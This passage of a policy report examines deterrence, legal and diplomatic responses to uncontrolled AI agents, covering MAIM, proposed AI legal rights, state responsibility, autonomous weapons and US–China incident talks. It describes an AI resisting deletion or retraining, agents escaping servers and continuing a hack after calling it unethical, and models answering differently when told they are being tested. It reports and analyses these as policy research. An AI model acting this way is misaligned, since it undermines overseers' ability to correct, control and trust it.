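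MAIM is meant to deter governments and developers, which have data centres to lose, rather than the AI systems that rivals would sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the arrangement requires "rational actors". MAIM could still reduce the danger of an uncontrolled agent by making states more cautious about what they build. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in a race might accept a more than 10 per cent chance of losing control, whereas the physicist Arthur Compton set a limit of three in a million for the risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. But destroying a developer's servers does not stop an agent that has already left them, and covertly tampering with a model's training could even make the model harder to control.

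Critics doubt that the threat would work even between states. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that the threat is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could carry it out without nuclear weapons. Its author had criticised the idea earlier with two RAND colleagues. The proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues relies more on cyberattacks than on missiles, and they write that one undiscovered flaw in a phone or an office chat program would be enough to spy on most AI companies. But spying on a project is much easier than stopping it, and a developer with backups and several data centres could resume work after an attack.

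AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) objects that states cannot reliably see how close their rivals are to superintelligence. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but a state applying MAIM would have to act on signs that a training run was about to become dangerous, so it might strike a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. To address this, *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes inspections, perhaps by AI systems that examine a facility's code and report only whether it breaks the agreed limits. This is a reasonable long-term answer, but it requires rivals to trust the inspecting system, and the paper itself calls the idea speculative.

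*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replied to the critics that September. It argues that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into an advantage nobody could overcome. In its view, states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so the practical task is to add measures that keep those threats stable. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks states would not want to interfere, but a weaker one to doubts about whether they could interfere effectively and would know when to.

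The political scientist James Fearon questions the fear behind MAIM. In his contribution to Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AGI is unlikely to let a state destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in one strike or block every missile. If he is right, a country that falls behind in AI could still deter an invasion. Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe, so a government could attack a rival's project out of mistaken fear. MAIM could therefore lead to a war over a weapon that would not have worked.

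### Trading with an AI system

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, propose that the law let capable AI systems make contracts, own property and sue over harm done to them, so that the systems would have something to lose. They note in their summary for the Institute for Law & AI that companies and nation-states already have such rights.

Under current law an AI system is its developer's property, and the developer can delete or retrain it at will. The developer will often want to, because a system whose goals match the developer's by 40 per cent is worth far less than a replacement that matches by 80 per cent. A system capable of planning would have reason to resist, and the police and courts would side with the developer. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between two players, humans and AI. Each can "attack", which means trying to disempower the other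 permanently, or "ignore", which means leaving the other alone. For humans, attacking includes shutting the system down or retraining it.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI system gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking gives the higher payoff in both cases, and the same is true for humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if they ignored each other. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

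A right not to be deleted would not reliably solve the problem. It would give an obedient AI system a share of the 5,000 that humans otherwise keep. The system needs more than 1,000, or it would do better to attack. Humans need more than 3,000, or they would prefer to leave the system alone, which would tempt it to attack. A split of 1,500 for the system and 3,500 for humans meets both conditions. But if the payoff for a one-sided attack were 3,999 instead of 5,000, no split could meet both. The system would also have reason to doubt humans' promise, because humans would lose whatever it gained.

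Contracts create new value. For example, an AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each completed deal gives each side a payoff of 3, while a one-sided attack gives the attacker 5,000 once and ends all trade. After 1,667 deals, the total payoff from trading exceeds the payoff from attacking.

That total gives a deal years away the same weight as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just require more deals. But discounting could also make trade the worse choice, however many deals were planned. If each deal has a probability *d* of being the last, trading is worth 3/*d* on average, which is more than 5,000 only when *d* is below 0.06 per cent. With one deal a day, both sides would need about an 80 per cent chance that trade would survive the next year. If *d* were 0.1 per cent,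 trading would be worth 3,000 and attacking would pay better. The payoffs are invented, but with any payoffs the peace depends on both sides expecting trade to last. Developers now replace their models every few months, which would give a system little reason to expect lasting trade.

Mutual attack also remains a stable outcome after the AI system has rights, because a system that expects an attack gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing by offering a deal. Salib and Goldstein therefore want governments to grant the rights early, while people can still easily control the systems. Giving up some of that control would be a sacrifice, which would make people's good faith more convincing.

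The argument applies to AI systems of moderate power. People can control weaker systems without bargaining, and a system that could defeat humanity without losing anything would have little reason to bargain. A moderately powerful system might still hire people for minor jobs, even if it did every job better than they could, so that it could use its limited chips for the work it valued most. If energy were scarce instead of chips, the system would have a reason to take the energy that people need to live.

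### Commitment, verification and rewards

Salib and Goldstein concede that a contract not to attack would be worthless, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. Courts could enforce small deals, but only in countries that recognised an AI system's rights. A system with copies in ten countries would have to trust ten governments, and one frightened government could end the trade for all ten.

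Officials would also need to know which AI system they were dealing with. Salib and Goldstein do not settle how to tell one system from another, though they suggest that identical copies working together might count as a single decision-maker. A government could not easily check whether a deal with one copy bound the rest, or whether the system had hidden other copies. Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems any right to broad privacy, to copy themselves freely or to improve themselves. They suggest that systems might have to record how they use computing power and give regulators copies of their weights. Although an AI system working openly could meet these conditions, an uncontrolled agent on stolen servers would already have broken most of them.

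Paying such an agent to leave a hospital's network would be like paying a ransom, in that it might end one attack but encourage more, including by people who release agents to share the proceeds. Salib and Goldstein's proposal differs because the system would have rights before any crisis and could lose money or freedoms by breaking the rules. They would base the penalty on how much a violation helped the system gain power, even if it had done no harm yet.

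The more serious worry is that property would make a dangerous system stronger. Salib and Goldstein accept that a moderately powerful system could use its wealth to become powerful enough to no longer need people. They still expect rights to prevent more harm than they cause, because in their model conflict is almost certain without them. Anyone who thinks careful training and control could avoid the conflict has much less reason to take the risk.

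### Who answers for an AI agent?

International legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and duties under international law and to bring claims. States have it, and in 1949 the International Court of Justice held that the United Nations does too, because member states had given the organisation tasks it could not carry out without legal personality. States could also give AI systems legal personality, but none has. An AI system therefore cannot break a treaty or owe a country compensation, and a government has to take any complaint about one to a state or a company.

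The main rules on state responsibility are in articles the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001. A state is responsible when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Suppose a company in country A uses an agent for market research, and the agent breaks into a server at country B's foreign ministry. B first has to show that such intrusions can breach international law. Britain does not accept that a general rule of sovereignty forbids them, while France says that penetrating its systems can violate its sovereignty. B would have a stronger case if the agent had disabled the ministry's visa system than if it had only read files.

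The first route to A's responsibility is attribution of the intrusion itself. It depends on who was running the agent and for whom.

| Who was running the agent | Is the intrusion attributable to A? |
|---|---|
| A's intelligence service or another state body | Almost certainly, even if the agent exceeded its orders |
| The company, on A's instructions to enter the server | Yes |
| The company, on a lawful task for A that the agent exceeded | Usually not, unless A effectively controlled the operation |
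| The company, for its own purposes | No, unless A later adopts the intrusion as its own |
| Nobody | No |

The market research example belongs in the fourth row. Most of the known incidents of 2026 do too, because developers were running the agents for their own purposes. The British AI Security Institute's tests belong in the first row. If one of its agents had damaged a foreign ministry's server, Britain could not easily have blamed the company that made the model.

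The second route is failure of due diligence, which means that a state did not take reasonable steps to stop harm coming from its territory. The classic case is *Corfu Channel*, also decided in 1949. Mines in Albanian waters had killed more than 40 British sailors. The court did not find that Albania had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because it must have known about them and gave no warning. A state has to make a proper effort to prevent the harm with the means it has, but it does not have to succeed.

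In the example, A has probably not breached this duty while its officials know nothing about the agent. Once the company or B tells them, they should have the company stop the agent, preserve the agent's records and help B find out what the agent accessed. If they do nothing for a month, B has a much stronger claim against A, even though the company caused the intrusion. In the Medicare case, a similar claim against the United States would depend partly on when American officials learned of the breach.

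Because the duty depends on what a government knows, a government might prefer not to monitor its companies closely. Incident reporting laws make that harder, since officials who have received a report cannot claim they did not know. Governments also disagree about whether due diligence is binding in cyberspace. UN members have endorsed a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber operations, but Britain and Israel doubt that it has become a legal duty under customary international law.

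If A is responsible, it must end the breach and repair the harm. To make A comply, B may also take countermeasures, which are proportionate acts that would otherwise be unlawful. If nobody controls the agent and A has done what it reasonably could, B has no such right against A. B might still disable a server in A and plead necessity. It would have to show that this was the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger, and that it did not seriously harm an essential interest of A. This plea is more useful against an uncontrolled agent than the rules on punishment, because it does not require anyone to be at fault.

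B can also sue or prosecute the company in B's courts. Damages are of limited use if the company has no assets in B and A's courts will not enforce the judgment. Prosecution is harder, because hacking offences usually require intent and the company did not intend the break-in. The offence Australia is considering, for developers that fail to take reasonable steps, would fill this gap.

### Agents that follow the law

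Developers could also train AI systems to be internally motivated to comply with the law. Salib and Goldstein cite the main proposal for this, *Law-Following AI* by Cullen O'Keefe and three colleagues (2025). O'Keefe and colleagues worry about "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to their users and will commit crimes for them. A law-following agent would refuse to commit those crimes. The law could give it duties without giving it rights, and people would still be responsible for the harm it caused. Salib and Goldstein want external incentives as well, so that a court could take money or freedoms from an AI system that broke the rules.

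For the agent at the foreign ministry, a law-following design would be better than any claim afterwards, because the agent would stop when the server refused it access. Unauthorised access is a crime in most countries, so the agent would not need to settle a difficult question of international law. Other tasks would be harder. When an agent works across borders, one country may require what another forbids, and the agent's designers would have to decide which law takes priority.

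Agents continued the attack on Hugging Face even after acknowledging that it was unethical. Teaching a model what the law says is therefore much easier than making it comply. A regulator would have to test the model's behaviour under pressure instead of asking it about the rules. Designing a model to comply also would not constrain a version that someone had retrained after downloading the weights.

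Governments would also have to decide whether their own AI agents should follow foreign law. Intelligence services deliberately spy on other countries' ministries, which usually breaks those countries' laws. A state that exempted the AI agents its intelligence services use would be building systems trained to break into government networks, and it would least want to lose control of those systems.

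## What limits do states accept on the autonomous systems they deploy themselves?

Beyond the general laws of war, states accept almost no binding limits on the autonomous systems in their own armed forces. Most nuclear-armed states have promised to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the US military has internal rules on autonomous weapons. Outsiders have little means of checking compliance with either. In November 2026, after more than a decade of talks, governments gave themselves two more years to write international rules and left open whether these would be binding.

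Once switched on, an autonomous weapon chooses and attacks its targets without human approval. The operator may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Some of these weapons use AI, while others follow simple rules about what their sensors detect. A government that delegates such decisions could end up in a conflict that no official chose, even if every AI agent stays within its orders and under human control.

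### How two machines could start a fight

Suppose two rival states, X and Y, guard a shared border with drones and air defences that respond automatically. The times below are illustrative.

1. **0 seconds.** A navigation fault sends one of X's surveillance drones across the border.
2. **5 seconds.** Y's air-defence battery classifies the drone as hostile and points its targeting radar at it.
3. **10 seconds.** The drone's software treats the radar as a sign of attack, jams it and calls armed drones to help.
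4. **20 seconds.** Y's battery treats the jamming as proof of hostile intent and shoots the drone down.
5. **40 seconds.** X's armed drones fire at the battery and kill its crew.
6. **60 seconds.** Y's rocket launchers return fire at the drones' base inside X.

Every machine has followed its rules, but by the time the duty officers have read the first alert, both countries have suffered an attack. Each has records that appear to show the other side attacked first. Their leaders now have to decide whether to stop fighting, which is politically harder than deciding not to start.

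Whether such an exchange grows or dies out depends on how strongly each side responds. If every response is 20 per cent stronger than the action that provoked it, the fighting becomes about ten times as intense after 13 responses, which takes about a minute if they come five seconds apart. If every response is 20 per cent weaker, the fighting falls to about a tenth of its original intensity after ten responses.

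The two sides may respond differently. If X's systems respond with *a* times the force they receive and Y's with *b* times, each round multiplies the intensity by *ab*, so the exchange grows only when *ab* is greater than 1. If *b* is 1.25, X can still end the spiral alone by keeping *a* below 0.8. But an enemy attacking on purpose would exploit this restraint.

A five-minute wait before each response would also help, because it would stretch the 13 responses to about an hour, long enough for the two governments to talk. But an air-defence battery can't wait five minutes to intercept a missile. A government could therefore let machines shoot down whatever is coming at them but require a person to approve any strike on the place it came from. In the example, this rule would have ended the exchange after the fourth step, with one drone lost and no deaths.

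No war is known to have started this way, but parts of the process have occurred. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries misidentified a British jet and a US Navy jet as missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, automated trading helped push American share prices down by about 9 per cent within minutes. Prices began to recover after an exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading in one important futures contract for five seconds.

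A cyber exchange could be even faster, and the source of the attack would be less certain. If the attacker had hijacked a hospital's computers in a third country, a defence program that automatically disabled the attacking server might shut down the hospital.

### Language models as national leaders

A language model could advise on whether to escalate a crisis, a much broader decision than those an air-defence battery makes. Researchers have studied this by having models play national leaders.

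In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put copies of the same model in charge of eight simulated nations. Over 14 turns, each nation chose from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers tested five models and ran each of three scenarios ten times per model. They scored every action on a scale from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack.

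All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a significant decline in escalation later. In the scenario without an initial conflict, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. Nuclear attacks made up about 7 per cent of all actions by GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without safety training. Rivera and colleagues call their work a proof of concept, and developers have long since replaced all five models.

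Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three later models lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. In each turn, the model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, each choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games.

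| Share of the model's games in which it | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threatened a strategic nuclear strike or went further | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, when it chose a very severe step and the simulation made the action more severe than the one chosen, as it sometimes did. The opponent saw only the result, so it could not tell an accident from a deliberate attack, as in the border example.

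GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. No model chose any of the eight concessions among the 30 options, even when it was losing.

The design of the games probably explains part of this. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game, so restraint was often a losing strategy. The deadlines were also tied to particular scenarios, which makes it hard to separate the effect of time pressure from the effects of other features of those scenarios.

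*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes three small tests that support this explanation. Two nuclear-armed states had a border dispute, and the models avoided war even after the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear attacks began only when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson therefore suspect that a game's objectives matter more than the model's disposition. But their models also wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list, and there were too few runs to show which difference mattered.

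The models' training texts may be another cause. Panda and Reddie (2026) note in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that published work on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than backing down. Both explanations could be right, since an instruction to win might lead models to use the strategies that dominate their training texts. Panda and Reddie also warn that games between models provide evidence about how models behave, but little about how human leaders would.

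Models seem far more restrained when they answer a single question. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to 151 nuclear policy scenarios, varied by country and wording. In the scenarios about escalation, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers, but the most aggressive model recommended threatening to use them in 22 per cent.

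The contrast with Payne's 95 per cent is smaller than it looks, because his figure is for whole games of about 31 decisions each. A small risk in each decision can become a large one over a long crisis. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, nearly half of the games would include it, and a chance of about 9 per cent per decision would be enough to reach 95 per cent.

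The models were also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same question about escalation five times, all five answers agreed in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. An official who consulted such a model only once would not see this variation.

Testing a model before it enters service may not reveal how it will behave afterwards. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average score was about 21. When he added a sentence saying this was a test of alignment with human values, every model's score fell, and the average dropped to about 7.

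An earlier experiment offers some support for hotlines. In the simplest version of the game in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), two models repeatedly chose between attacking and doing nothing, and 65 per cent of games ended in war. When the models could send each other messages, the share fell to 42.5 per cent, although nothing forced them to keep their promises. It rose to 100 per cent when they knew which round would be the last.

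None of these experiments tested a system that a military uses. Such a system would have its own instructions, data and tools, and officers could ignore its advice. The results are a good reason not to trust an untested model in a crisis, but they cannot show how likely a particular military system is to escalate.

### What the existing rules require

| Rule or promise | Who is bound | What it requires | Can outsiders check compliance? |
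|---|---|---|---|
| International humanitarian law | Parties to an armed conflict | Distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions | Partly, from the effects of an attack |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | Its 128 parties | Nothing specific to autonomous weapons yet | There is nothing to check yet |
| UN General Assembly resolutions | Nobody | They recommend talks and new rules | No |
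| US-China statement of November 2024 | The two governments, politically | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| US-led political declaration of 2023 | The states that endorse it, politically | Legal reviews, testing, senior oversight and the ability to switch systems off | No |
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | The US military | Appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and senior review of some weapons | Congress can, to some extent |
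| China's 2022 position at the UN | Nobody | It proposes a ban on weapons with five features | No |

**Nuclear weapons.** In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues find that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have made some promise of this kind.

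The short Lima statement does not define human control or mention the warning systems and analysis that a leader would rely on. A president with ten minutes to decide could keep full control of the launch order while relying on an automated assessment that missiles were on their way. Neither country lets the other inspect its nuclear command systems, so each has to trust the other's promise. The promise still has some value because officials can cite it when someone proposes automating a launch.

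The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. Almost 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024, but China and Russia had not. Endorsing states agree to test military AI for well-defined uses, and to make sure they can detect unintended behaviour and shut a system down. An early version also called for human control of nuclear weapons, but the final text left this out.

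**American policy.** The Pentagon's directive requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. Senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy defence secretary can waive this review when there is an urgent military need. Congress requires annual reports on approvals and deployments until 2029.

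The directive has exceptions that matter for escalation. Defensive systems that protect bases and vehicles from sudden attacks are exempt from the senior review if an operator supervises them and they fire only at equipment. Many air-defence batteries fit this description. The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, so an automated cyber exchange would fall outside it. Because the directive is an internal policy, the Pentagon can rewrite it without another country's consent.

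China told the UN in 2022 that states should ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as lethal, free of human control throughout their use, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon apparently has to have all five features to count. If so, the ban would not cover a weapon with an ordinary off switch, and armies would have little reason to want the weapons it did cover. China has not published an approval procedure for its own forces comparable to the American one.

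### The talks on autonomous weapons

The main negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols already restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

Before the review conference of November 2026, a group of government experts had agreed on the elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons, but not on its legal status. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, none of them a major military power, then proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. About 100 states wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal.

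Russia also slowed the talks. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that its procedural objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings. Ukraine was among the states that supported or were open to a protocol, according to LB.ua's Ukrainian report *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). Both sides in Ukraine's war with Russia use increasingly autonomous drones.

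The parties reached a compromise early on 21 November. The expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The agreement is progress because the experts now have a text to produce, but the states that opposed a treaty gave up nothing and can block a binding protocol in 2028 as easily as they did in 2026.

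Support for new rules is much clearer in the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. The Assembly's first resolution on the subject passed by 152 votes to 4 in December 2023, and another passed by 166 to 3 a year later. In October 2026, 163 states in one of the Assembly's committees supported a call to negotiate an instrument. These votes put pressure on opponents but do not bind them.

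### A new treaty or existing law?

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and restrict the rest. Humanitarian law already requires someone to decide, before an attack, whether a person is a combatant and whether the likely harm to civilians is excessive. The ICRC argues that a commander who does not know where or when a weapon will strike cannot make these decisions properly, and that it may be hard to hold anyone accountable if the weapon then kills civilians. The UN human rights office also fears that, without a ban, armed groups and criminals will find it easier to obtain weapons that target people.

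States that prefer existing law reply that it applies to every weapon, including new ones. A commander who releases a weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers is already breaking the law, and states can review new weapons before using them. The United States has also argued that autonomous functions could make attacks more precise and spare civilians. A badly worded treaty might also ban defensive systems, which have to react faster than a person can. These states also doubt they can rely on rivals to comply.

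*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nobody has a method for verifying whether an advanced model would make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. An inspector could not tell from the outside of a drone whether it needed human approval to fire, and an army could change that requirement with a software update after the inspection.

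A treaty can still be useful when compliance is hard to verify. The convention's 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons has no inspection system, yet no army is known to have made them a regular part of its arsenal. But states have far more reason to cheat on limits on autonomous drones, because drones are already very useful in battle and blinding lasers never were.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could leave the consensus forum and write one among themselves. Some observers and former military officials want states to prepare for this, according to the Greek report *ΟΗΕ* (InfoCom, 2026). Campaigners for a ban on anti-personnel landmines did the same in the 1990s, and most countries joined the resulting treaty. The United States, Russia and China did not, and several European countries near Russia later decided to leave. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could discourage their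 sale and use in many countries without restricting the most advanced arsenals.

Neither approach deals well with the border example. Humanitarian law governs how parties to a conflict may attack, but contains little about preventing two machines from starting a conflict. A ban on weapons that target people would not cover drones and batteries that fire at each other, although a ban on unpredictable weapons might.

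A narrower agreement on automatic retaliation would address this danger more directly. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their warships and aircraft would not simulate attacks on each other at sea, and their navies met regularly to discuss violations. Rivals today could similarly agree on how drones behave near a border and require human approval for strikes on each other's territory. Each side could see many violations for itself, so these promises would be easier to check than a general commitment to human control.

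## Can rival states work together against an uncontrolled AI system?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. By early December neither had publicly shown that the channel worked. Enemies have run similar arrangements before, and their experience suggests that rivals can warn each other about an AI agent without much trust. Removing an agent that has spread through both countries would take far more cooperation.

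The United States and China matter most because they have most of the world's AI computing power, so an uncontrolled agent that needed advanced chips would probably be running in one of them. Each government is also likely to suspect the other first. In every run of RAND's exercise, the players asked for a private channel to China.

### From Woodside to Washington

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, in November 2023 and agreed that their governments should discuss the risks of advanced AI. Officials held the first talks in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American technology restrictions. The Chinese delegation's leader was a diplomat responsible for North American affairs, a poor fit for a technical agenda. The talks produced no joint statement, and the governments never held a second round, although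 the two leaders issued their statement on nuclear weapons in November 2024.

Interest in cooperation revived in spring 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal left out chip export controls, the most bitter technology dispute between the two countries. Leaving them out probably made a quick agreement easier.

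Bessent made the proposal during a round of trade talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that the two sides held their first AI dialogue at those talks, under their economic and trade consultation mechanism. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. President Trump and Xi approved the channel at their Washington summit five days after the proposal.

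### Two accounts of one agreement

The White House released its *Fact Sheet* (2026) late on 25 September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the fact sheet's main terms, and The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the version published by China's foreign ministry.

| | White House | Chinese government |
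|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Term for the technology | Both sides agreed to say "super intelligence" | "AI" |

The two texts describe the same arrangement in different words. Translation could worsen the confusion over the new American term. The simplest remedy is a form, agreed in both languages, on which the sender describes what the system did.

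Neither text defines an incident or specifies how much each side must tell the other. Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager, told AFP that everything depends on these details and on "who sits at each end", The Straits Times reports. His examples of possible incidents were a stolen model, an intrusion that uses AI and a market crash. An American company whose model had been stolen would be unlikely to want its government to tell China, since China might have stolen it. The finance officials who negotiated the channel would be suited to handling a market crash, but they would need specialists from elsewhere to deal with an intrusion.

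China and the US also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The two governments need to link the military line to the AI safety line. If an AI agent disabled a radar station, officers would probably use the military line, while the people who could identify the agent would be on the AI safety line.

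### What happened in November

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said that Washington and Beijing had agreed on, and were still setting up, a direct line for warnings about serious incidents. He wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

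Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. China's account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, while the United States had not yet published one when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared. Trump later told NBC that he and Xi wanted at least minimal safeguards but had not defined them, according to the Romanian report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*.

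Bessent described a firmer result, telling CNBC the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This would be much broader than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. China's official news agency, Xinhua, reported only that Xi had urged both countries to keep AI under human control.

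The leaders' meeting was separate from the AI dialogue. United Daily News reported that the governments had confirmed the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, and a Chinese-language commentary by Gilad Abiri in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still listed it on 24 November as due that month. It is unclear whether officials met on the 27th. The governments have agreed to the channel, but neither has announced contact points, a test message or a real alert, so it remains unproven.

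Because the channel is part of the trade talks, it has senior sponsors and regular meetings, but it is also exposed to trade disputes. A new American rule limiting Chinese access to advanced chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi met, according to The Standard's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand*. WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms* reports that three American agencies warned companies on 30 November about doing business in China, and that Beijing accused Washington the next day of "smearing" it. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

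It is also hard for outsiders to tell who is responsible for the US-China AI dialogue on the Chinese side. On 8 October a reporter asked the foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson told him to ask the department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn's Chinese-language report *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*.

### What a working channel needs

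The channel depends first on domestic reporting, because a government can pass on only what it knows. The American state laws do not require anyone to forward incident reports to the federal officials who would warn China, so those officials might first learn of a breach from the press.

The two sides also need a threshold for warnings, to avoid too many false alarms, which are also a risk with domestic reporting rules. A workable rule might require a warning when an agent has entered a government or critical infrastructure system in the other country without permission, or when an agent is running somewhere its operator cannot stop it. Other warnings could be voluntary.

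Technical staff have to be on duty on both sides, because a diplomat cannot tell whether a list of network addresses is plausible. China's CNCERT and America's CISA already do similar work, but they would need authority to answer factual questions without clearing each answer with a minister.

The last requirement is protecting secrets. A developer can describe a break-in without revealing its model's design, but a government will also want to hide how it watches networks and where its own spies are. The two sides therefore have to limit warnings to what the receiver needs to cut off the agent's access.

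### One warning, from discovery to reply

Suppose an American developer discovers at noon that one of its AI agents broke into a Chinese provincial power company's office network the night before.

1. **Noon.** Staff stop the agent, save its records and check whether other agents have the same access.
2. **2 p.m.** The developer calls the American office that runs the channel.
3. **4 p.m.** Officials check the developer's account and ask the intelligence agencies whether they have an operation in the same network.
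4. **6 p.m.** The duty officer sends a warning. It gives the time of entry, the addresses and accounts the agent used, the files it changed, and the time of the next message. It does not describe the model.
5. **6.10 p.m.** The Chinese duty officer confirms receipt, without accepting the American explanation.
6. **Overnight.** Chinese specialists compare the details with the power company's own logs and cancel the stolen credentials.
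7. **The next morning.** China replies that the logs match, except for one connection that the warning did not mention, and asks whether it was the same agent.
8. **Later that day.** The Americans explain the connection or admit that they cannot. The exchange continues until both sides are satisfied that the agent's access is closed.

The third step is the most awkward because, if American spies were already in the network, the warning would lead Chinese investigators to them. U.S. officials would be tempted to delay the warning or leave out an address. Chinese officials know this, so they would suspect that any gap in the warning was hiding an American operation.

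The Chinese government would have other reasons for doubt. The Americans might be admitting a small intrusion to explain away a larger one, or trying to learn what Chinese defenders can see. The developer might have misunderstood its own agent, or someone might have forged the message. As researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that an intrusion by AI agents was not a deliberate attack.

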